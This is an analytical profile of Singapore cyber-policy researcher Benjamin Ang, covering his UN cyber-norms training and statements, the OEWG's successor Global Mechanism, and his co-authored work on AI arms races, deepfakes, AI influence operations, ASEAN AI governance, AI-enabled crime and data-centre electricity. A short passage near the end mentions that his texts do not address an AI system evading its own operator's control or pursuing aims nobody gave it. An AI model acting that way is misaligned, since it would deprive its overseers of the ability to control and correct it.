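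These workshops supported the Norms Implementation Checklist, which Singapore and the UN agreed in 2020 to develop. Singapore and Malaysia completed the ASEAN version in 2024. The Strategist's *ASEAN cyber norms need broad stakeholder engagement* (2025) called its release in October 2024 a landmark because the checklist turned the eleven norms into practical steps. Governments can use it to decide which skills and institutions to build first.

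Ang lectured to ASEAN officials on the programme in March 2022 and took part in a workshop at UN headquarters that July. He also teaches on the UN-Singapore Cyber Fellowship, which began in 2022 and runs twice a year for diplomats and senior cybersecurity officials from UN member states. They study policy, strategy and operations, and get to know people they may need to call during an incident. In August 2023 he lectured the fellows on norms and on confidence-building measures, steps such as exchanging contact details so that states are less likely to misread one another. He was also a trainer for an online UN course on cyber diplomacy.

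In Singapore, much of his teaching has been for the security services. His speaker biography for Singapore International Cyber Week, the Cyber Security Agency's annual conference, mentions lectures at the staff colleges of the armed forces and the Home Team (the police, civil defence force and other home affairs agencies). The lectures covered cyber conflict, information operations, foreign interference and hybrid threats, which combine such methods with other forms of pressure. In September 2022, he lectured civil defence officers on foreign interference in domestic politics. His audiences include officials from ministries that help fund and oversee RSIS, so the teaching puts him in regular contact with people who may later apply the policies he writes about.

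In April 2021 he also gave guest lectures on the UN framework for state behaviour in cyberspace for two defence colleges, the George Marshall Center in Germany and the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies in Hawaii. That October he gave a guest lecture to a Columbia University class on cyber conflict.

In August 2019 Ang spoke on quantum computing at an event in Geneva held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. That December he took part in INTERPOL workshops to draft a guidebook on cybercrime strategy. He discussed international cooperation against ransomware at Singapore International Cyber Week in October 2022. He also gave a keynote on regulating technology for digital security at an OECD forum. In September 2023 he joined a Red Cross round table in Geneva on how the laws of war apply when civilians take part in cyber operations.

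Some of these events were on opposite sides of political divides. In October 2023 he spoke at a conference of the Gorchakov Fund, a Russian public diplomacy body, and gave a talk for the International Institute for Strategic Studies on lessons from Russia's war against Ukraine. The list is evidence of interest in his views, but not of any effect on policy.

### Statements to the United Nations

CENS took its experience of training to the Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), in which all UN members could discuss security in the use of information and communications technologies. The General Assembly created this second OEWG for 2021 to 2025. It dealt with threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity building, and worked by consensus. Singapore's ambassador to the UN, Burhan Gafoor, chaired it. Companies, universities and other non-state groups could apply to attend the formal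 sessions, but a single state could block them. Those admitted had a few minutes each to speak.

The written text of CENS's statement of 27 July 2022, *Remarks by the Centre of Excellence for National Security* (2022), carries the names of Tan and Ang, who was by then the centre's deputy head. They offered three observations on capacity building, the training and other help that gives states the skills and institutions to handle cyber threats.

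First, officials were eager to learn, and many who returned in later years reported progress for themselves and their institutions. Second, courses worked better when academics, companies, civil society and governments taught together. Otherwise a policy might be technically impossible, or a technical proposal might ignore public and private interests. Third, participants wanted training that continued over time and was open to all states. Ang and Tan called for neutral programmes to keep politics out of the training.

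On 9 March 2023, CENS told a meeting on capacity building that outside experts can help governments through difficult legal discussions, such as when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force, how far states must prevent harm from their own territory, and whether the world needs a binding treaty. It said experts could convene study groups and help governments write position papers for the OEWG.

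Ang and Tan credited outsiders with an objective and non-political approach. Outsiders are probably also useful because a professor can work through a hypothetical case and change sides halfway, while a diplomat who answers a legal question at the UN may commit a government to the answer. This freedom could be especially useful in ASEAN, where governments have avoided precise positions. But experts have national and professional loyalties too, and a small state that relies on them to draft its position may end up adopting their views.

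The same statement advised trainers to use detailed technical case studies as academic exercises, with no "political finger pointing" at any government. This is good practice when officials from rival countries train together, because an argument about guilt can easily take up the time meant for learning how the attack worked. But the advice leaves out practice in judging whether a state broke a norm, which officials eventually need because the norms are about the conduct of states. Trainers could use invented countries for that part of the course.

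By March 2024, CENS had also told the OEWG that few people who run or protect critical infrastructure attended the UN talks, according to Digital Watch's *Dedicated stakeholder session* (2024). The CENS speaker offered to organise study groups that would bring these people together with states, and made a similar offer for AI experts. The point about operators is strong, because diplomats who promise to protect power stations need to understand the threats that engineers face.

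All these observations come from trainers describing programmes they helped to run, and the trainers recommend more of the work that CENS does. Officials who return for another course are also likely to be those who found the first one useful, so their reports of progress are weak evidence of how other participants fared. CENS described itself to the OEWG as an independent think tank, but Singapore's Cyber Security Agency manages the centre that hosts much of the training, and the government committed S$30 million to cyber capacity building up to 2026.

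In July 2023, Ang was one of two moderators at a regional meeting organised by ORF America and RSIS. ORF America reported that participants thought many countries in the region still lacked basic capabilities and suggested more training inside those countries. Their suggestion is a fair criticism of courses that bring a few officials to Singapore, although it does not measure what those officials learned.

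An independent evaluator could compare what governments did before and after sending officials to the training. One possible measure is whether a state has designated its critical infrastructure sectors. According to *The OEWG on ICTs 2021-2025*, a United Nations transcript from July 2025, Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations told the group that half of the world's states had not yet done so, which makes the norms on protecting those sectors hard to apply. If the training works, states that took part should be more likely to have designated them than similar states that did not.

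### The Global Mechanism and the parallel process

The OEWG ended in July 2025 with a consensus report that created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) called this a major achievement but questioned what was given up to reach consensus. The new body held its organisational meeting in March 2026.

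That month Tan and Ang (2026), in *Unpacking the Upcoming Global Mechanism on ICTs*, forecast that progress would be "painfully incremental, if any", especially on norms and international law. They reasoned that states had used offensive cyber operations in conflicts from Ukraine to Venezuela and Iran, and were unlikely to give them up even where the law forbade them. This was more pessimistic than Ang's view in 2018, when he saw the main problem as a lack of agreement on the rules, because he and Tan now also doubted that states would follow them.

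They expected better results from capacity building and confidence-building, where many governments were still willing to cooperate. That is plausible, because a state sacrifices less by training an official than by giving up a weapon. This is also the field where CENS has the most to offer.

A small number of states insisted that the forum was for governments only, and had vetoed many non-state experts during the OEWG. CENS was accredited, but Tan and Ang wrote that many states were absent during the brief time for outside speakers.

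They proposed a parallel process, an idea they had first raised at the OEWG's final session. Experts would meet separately to work through complex technical and legal questions, then present joint reports to the Global Mechanism's main meetings. Interested governments could take part informally. Nobody would need accreditation for the separate meetings, so no state could veto a participant, and experts would have far longer than a few minutes to make their case.

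The proposal deals well with the shortage of time but less well with the shortage of attention, since governments that skip a short speech can also ignore a long report. States that want experts kept out might even cite the separate meetings as a reason to refuse them seats in the official ones. Tan and Ang did not say who would pay for the process, choose the participants or settle disagreements over a joint report.

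Other groups had focused on changing the official rules. At the July 2025 session, several speakers backed a joint statement calling for better access, and one supported a plan led by Canada and Chile to overcome the single-state veto. Both approaches can be pursued at once, but the first months of the Global Mechanism suggest that the official route is still difficult. At its first full session, in July 2026, 14 accredited organisations asked to speak and had four minutes each. A youth representative complained that states had objected to more than 60 other organisations without giving reasons. More than 30 organisations and experts protested the "unprecedented number of objections" in a statement that Global Partners Digital (2026) helped coordinate.

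These objections strengthen the case for a separate forum, though it would not be free of politics. At the same session, a speaker from the Moscow State Institute of International Relations argued for binding treaties over voluntary norms, a dispute that has divided governments for years. Experts in a separate forum would have to report such disagreements openly or leave out the hardest questions.

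In March 2026 Tan and Ang wrote that their idea had received positive feedback but needed national, regional and international support. It is unclear whether the idea has since found a sponsor. Robert Collett, who directs the consultancy Developing Capacity, told the July session that outside groups had met beforehand to agree how they could help. Those meetings could be a starting point for the regular study and reporting that Tan and Ang have in mind.

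## Heading the centre and writing on AI (2023 to 2026)

Ang became head of CENS in 2023. RSIS already described him as deputy head in October 2021, in *Deep Dive Into DeepFakes* (2021), a notice about press coverage, and still did in February 2023. He was head by 8 December 2023, when the Straits Times published Sagun-Trajano and Ang's *We Need to Prevent A Global AI Arms Race Now* (2023).

Before his promotion, he led the centre's work on cyber and digital threats. He is now also responsible for its research on radicalisation, polarisation and social cohesion.

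### Current posts

FIT, the technology cluster that Ang also runs, looks for subjects where science meets national security and develops those that might become new research areas for the school. RSIS lists the cluster's staff as Ang and two researchers, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Ysa Marie Cayabyab, who also co-wrote much of his work on AI. Colleagues elsewhere in RSIS wrote many of the publications on the cluster's page. Since September 2023, the cluster's bulletin, *Science, Technology and Security*, has had issues on AI, space, energy, quantum technology and AI-enabled crime.

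His third post at RSIS is head of Digital Impact Research, whose team also produces a podcast.

Outside RSIS, he is co-chief data officer of AI Singapore, the national programme for building the country's AI capabilities. He already held the post when he was deputy head, according to an undated biography from that time, and a conference biography from October 2025 gives the full title as Co-Chief Data Officer (Policy). His biographies do not describe the duties. Judging only by the title, he may advise on rules for collecting, sharing and protecting data while a colleague handles the technical side. The post is relevant to his writing on AI regulation because he comments on rules for a technology that the programme exists to develop.

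### Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

He began publishing on AI before his promotion. In March 2023 he wrote a newspaper commentary with Terence Ho and Shashi Jayakumar about letting civil servants use ChatGPT, and that September he contributed to the FIT bulletin's AI issue. In December 2023 he published a more ambitious article on an AI arms race, with Trajano as first author.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had suggested that the world set up an international agency to govern AI. Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 because of similar concerns about nuclear weapons. Sagun-Trajano and Ang asked how far the comparison holds.

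They described one race among major powers to build the best AI-guided weapons, and another among technology companies and governments for commercial advantage. In the second race, companies release tools before the tools have adequate safeguards, and criminals and propagandists can then use them for cyberattacks, disinformation and abusive images. In China, a man transferred 4.3 million yuan (more than S$800,000) to someone who used face-swapping software to pose as his friend.

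They worried about the military race for a different reason. If both sides in a conflict rely on AI, their systems may react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before anyone can intervene. They compared this with "flash crashes" in financial markets, when automated traders set one another off.

Many people therefore wanted an AI version of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, with inspectors to look for violations. Sagun-Trajano and Ang noted that the original treaty is far from perfect. Five nuclear powers kept their weapons, a handful of other states never signed, and the world still has more than 12,000 warheads. They thought governments could do better with AI if they acted before the technology took off, but saw three difficulties:

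- Private companies develop and distribute much of the technology, so a treaty between states would have a limited effect.
- Nuclear weapons require reactors and enrichment plants, whereas a team can develop AI in an ordinary office.
- A nuclear test is conspicuous, but someone can test an AI tool discreetly, for example by using it to spread hate speech anonymously.

The first difficulty is real but not unique to AI. States often carry out treaties by regulating the companies on their territory, and they could license AI developers the same way. The more likely obstacle is a lack of will, or the fear that another country will offer its companies easier terms.

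The second is only partly right. A small team can adapt or misuse a finished model from an office, but training the most capable models takes large data centres of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. Inspectors could look for these, at least at the training stage. Ang's own article on AI and electricity, published in May 2026, gives further reason to doubt that the ordinary office is typical.

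The authors thought cooperation between the United States and China could help most, but called it improbable while policymakers in both countries treated their competition as an arms race. The authors' own headline uses the same language. They put more hope in the UN's new advisory body of 38 experts, the declaration on AI risks that governments signed at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and guidelines on secure AI development that 18 countries, including Singapore, had endorsed. They noted that China and Russia had not taken part in the guidelines.

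They wanted armed forces to build human controls into their AI systems, and regulators to hold companies responsible for testing and safeguards. They doubted that the major powers would restrain themselves, so they called for pressure through diplomacy, trade and moral persuasion. As an example of successful pressure, they cited the demand that company executives act on climate change. This example is not very reassuring, because a company can announce an emissions target and then miss it. A military commitment would be even harder to check, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether a person or a program made a decision in combat.

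### Deepfakes in war

Deepfakes are video, audio or images manipulated or generated with AI, usually to show a person saying or doing something that never happened. Ang was discussing them well before ChatGPT. In a press interview that RSIS summarised in *Deepfakes, Nudes and the Threat to National Security* (2019), he said a state trying to disrupt a rival will put out fakes on both sides of a political argument to make people distrust one another. In the worst case, their anger could turn violent.

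He returned to the subject in July 2024 in *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence*, written with Muhammad Faizal, an RSIS researcher on regional security. Fake videos of Singapore's leaders had been circulating since at least 2023. Early ones promoted cryptocurrency schemes, but later ones showed Lee Hsien Loong, the former prime minister, commenting on international relations. Ang and Faizal (2024) argued that the later videos concerned the defence establishment as well as the police, because foreigners who did not know Lee might mistake his apparent remarks for Singapore's policy.

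They were most concerned about deepfakes combined with cyberattacks. Early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, attackers hacked a Ukrainian news website and posted a fake video in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The video was more credible there than it would have been on an anonymous social media account. In an audio deepfake in the Philippines, President Marcos appeared to order the armed forces to respond to Chinese attacks in the South China Sea. Ang and Faizal thought a recording like that could lead to a conflict neither government wanted.

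The danger is plausible, but their examples are better evidence that deepfakes have been tried than that they have worked. The Zelensky video was soon exposed and removed, and none of their examples includes a soldier or government that acted on a deepfake. The Philippine case may be more worrying, because a foreign commander might have only minutes to decide whether an order is genuine. In that situation, a reliable telephone line between the two armed forces would be more useful than better detection software.

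Ang and Faizal similarly recommended that cyber defenders in ASEAN countries talk regularly, so that a third party could not easily trick one state into blaming another. They pointed to the help Ukraine had received from US Cyber Command and Microsoft, which depended on relationships built over years. In Southeast Asia, such contacts could develop through the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE), a Singapore-based body set up under ASEAN's defence ministers.

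They also suggested regional agreements similar to a 2015 pact in which China and Russia promised not to attack each other in cyberspace, but conceded that this might be unattainable because ASEAN is not an alliance. Another drawback of the model is that the pact also promotes "cyber sovereignty", and Ang had observed in 2018 that China and Russia count online content as part of cyberspace. ASEAN members could promise not to attack one another without adopting that idea.

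### AI-powered influence operations

Six weeks later, Ang and Faizal (2024) wrote about text as well as video in *Enhancing ASEAN Cooperation Against AI-Powered Cyber Influence Operations*. OpenAI had just banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write divisive articles about the US presidential election, in an operation probably linked to Iran. Ang and Faizal compared generative AI with cheap commercial drones. The drones gave weaker armed forces some air power, and generative AI now lets them compete with major cyber powers in propaganda by producing text and images at low cost.

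They gave two reasons for Southeast Asia to care about an Iranian operation against the United States. Deeper divisions in American society might change US foreign policy, which would affect security across the Asia-Pacific. The methods are also easy to use elsewhere, since an operator can produce persuasive material in one country and send it anywhere. The second reason is much stronger because it does not depend on a long chain of events in Washington. North Korean hackers had already used AI to identify organisations and experts working on defence in the region, which would help them choose targets for deceptive emails.

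Ang and Faizal added that detection tools were still inadequate and that people wary of deepfakes might dismiss genuine recordings. The second problem affects governments directly, because a minister whose real statement looks fake needs another way to prove it is genuine, such as publishing it on an official channel at the same time.

They proposed that ASEAN's defence establishments start with what they already have, including ACICE's annual symposium and its platform for sharing information about malware, because such establishments guard their intelligence closely. A malware platform is less suited to information about influence operations, though. Two countries can compare a malicious file without discussing politics, but to compare an influence operation they may have to say which of its claims are false and who benefits. They may also disagree about whether it is a hostile campaign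 or legitimate criticism. Members could begin by sharing technical details, such as fake accounts and web addresses, and leave the political judgement to each government.

### Soft law and binding rules for AI

Trajano and Ang turned to regulation in "Soft but Ethical: The ASEAN Way to Data Protection and AI Governance", which the Safer Internet Lab published on 21 August 2025, with Trajano again as first author. ASEAN's approach relies on soft law, which consists of guidelines and principles that governments endorse but that are not legally binding. It issued a guide to AI ethics and governance in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI a year later, as described in Fulcrum's *What Is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia*. A roadmap for responsible AI, covering 2025 to 2030, followed in March 2025.

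Voluntary principles leave governments room to adjust as the technology changes, and they can help data move between countries whose laws differ. ASEAN also lacks the means to impose binding rules. Trajano pointed out in a 2025 brief for NBR, an American research organisation, that ASEAN has no parliament with the power to legislate, unlike the European Union. When she wrote the brief that September, no member had passed a binding law specifically on AI. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested that the voluntary approach could be a stopgap while members build their skills.

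The same writer warned that, in the meantime, some members might follow European rules and others American or Chinese ones. A company selling one AI product across the region would then face several sets of requirements. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) went further and called for a binding ASEAN agreement. It argued that members apply the guidelines unevenly because some lack money, institutions or skilled staff. Singapore leads the region in readiness for AI, while Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos are far behind.

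This is an odd argument for a treaty, because a government that lacks the trained regulators to apply a voluntary guide will still lack them under a legal duty. A better argument is that a company can ignore voluntary rules, and that a person harmed by its system has no right to compensation under them.

According to RSIS's summary of the paper, Trajano and Ang said soft law was flexible but saw gaps in it, including fragmented laws, a lack of enforceable safeguards and growing concern about misuse. They concluded that ASEAN must balance innovation with binding safeguards, and treated data protection as central to that effort.

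ASEAN members could create binding safeguards without a regional treaty by agreeing on a few common requirements and passing them as national laws. This would avoid the problem that ASEAN has no parliament. Trajano's brief lends the idea some support, since she thought regional harmonisation was still possible and cited ASEAN's joint cybersecurity strategy as a precedent. Data protection would be a sensible place to start because AI systems use so much personal information. However, countries would probably pass their laws at different times, and a company could base itself wherever enforcement was weakest.

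The paper's conclusion is compatible with Ang's support for voluntary cyber norms because AI rules mostly apply to companies, which a government can fine. Cyber norms cover the conduct of states, which no court can easily compel.

### AI and cybercrime

On 26 January 2026 FIT published a bulletin on AI-enabled crime. In its introduction, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybercrime, and the Reassessment of Security*, Trajano, Ang and Cayabyab (2026) argued that AI had made fraud, impersonation and malware faster, cheaper and easier to organise, but had not created entirely new kinds of crime. Police and companies therefore had less time to decide what to do, they argued, and often had to decide before knowing who was responsible or how far an attack had spread.

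The bulletin grew out of a tabletop exercise that FIT and Digital Impact Research organised in Singapore in October 2025 with the University of California, Berkeley and the cybersecurity company Fortinet. Officials, infrastructure operators, businesses and academics talked through an imaginary series of AI-enabled incidents that began with a breach at one company and grew to disrupt essential services.

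In *Responding to AI-Enabled Cybercrime*, Huang (2026) reported that participants wanted to know who had the authority to decide before they discussed technical tools. They were reluctant to name an attacker, partly because criminals can copy another group's methods to mislead investigators. They also waited to involve outside bodies until the evidence had built up or the damage had spread beyond one organisation.

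That last habit is risky if AI makes attacks spread faster, because the evidence may arrive too late. Helena Huang, a researcher at RSIS, suggested intermediate steps, in which a company could warn others in its sector or talk to the government without triggering a public announcement or emergency measures. This is probably the most useful idea in the bulletin, and it would take little effort to try. Companies might still hesitate if they feared an early warning could lead to a fine or a lawsuit, so regulators would need to say in advance how they would treat one.

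Trajano and colleagues concluded that governments should refine their existing arrangements rather than abandon them. Another contributor, Fitriani of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gave the example of Australia, which mostly applies general laws on cybercrime, telecommunications and online safety to AI. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can act against harmful material even when the offender is abroad or unknown.

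The conclusion is reasonable for fraud and impersonation, which are illegal whatever tools the criminal uses. The exercise is weaker evidence for it, because a discussion can expose confusion about who is in charge but cannot show whether existing staff and procedures would keep up with a real attack. A timed drill on working systems would be a better test.

### Electricity for AI

The bulletin's next issue dealt with energy as a physical limit on AI. *Powering the AI Era* (Cayabyab, Ang and Trajano, 2026) introduced its three articles on 25 May 2026. Data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and their demand had grown by roughly 12 per cent a year over five years. That share was small, but in some regions demand was beginning to grow faster than power stations and grids. Cayabyab, Ang and Trajano argued that access to reliable, affordable power now helps determine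 where companies build data centres, and that countries without it may fall further behind economically.

They found nuclear power attractive because it is low in carbon and, unlike wind and solar, runs day and night. They also listed regulatory approval, finance, public acceptance and long construction times as obstacles.

The last of these is especially awkward because demand growing at 12 per cent a year doubles in about six years, and a new reactor can easily take longer than that to plan and build. Two of the contributors, Hwang Yongsoo and Dongkeun Lee, therefore favoured extending the life of existing plants, raising their output and restarting closed ones. That works for countries such as the United States and South Korea, but Southeast Asia has no operating nuclear power stations. The Philippines hopes to revive its Bataan plant, which faces technical and financial problems. Zhang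 Hongzhou, writing on the Mekong countries, gave more weight to better-designed hydropower, although dams there are contested for their effects on people, the environment and relations between neighbouring countries.

### Which AI risks the texts address

Most of the AI texts Ang co-authored are about misuse. The cybercrime bulletin covers misuse by criminals, and the two articles with Faizal cover misuse by hostile states. Rivalry between states is the main subject of the 2023 arms race article and the background to both articles with Faizal. The energy introduction is about economic security.

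The arms race article discusses loss of human control as the danger that opposing military systems will escalate a conflict too fast for people to stop it. That article, the two with Faizal and the two bulletin introductions do not discuss an AI system that evades its own operator's control or pursues aims that nobody gave it. This may reflect the authors' field, since national security researchers usually start with an adversary, and in such a case there might not be one. Some of their advice would still apply. For example, an organisation whose own AI system caused a breach would also need to know who had the authority to shut it down.

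### *Wiring the Domains* and the 2026 cybersecurity strategy

Ang edited *Wiring the Domains* with Helena Huang, Eugene Tan and E-Reng Tan, and World Scientific published it in January 2026. It collects research by RSIS scholars on cybersecurity, digital change and emerging technologies, in three parts and a concluding chapter on where these fields may go next. The publisher lists subjects including AI, cyber diplomacy, submarine cables, biosecurity, space and nuclear power, with an emphasis on Southeast Asia. The book shares its name with the Digital Impact team's podcast.

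On 13 October 2026 Singapore announced a refreshed cybersecurity strategy. The government wants to hunt for threats and fix weaknesses before attackers strike, and to give defenders advanced tools, including AI. K. Shanmugam, by then a senior minister, said the country would try to act earlier, at national scale and as fast as its attackers, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026). CNA interviewed Ang about the strategy the same day in *Benjamin Ang on Singapore's cyber strategy* (2026).
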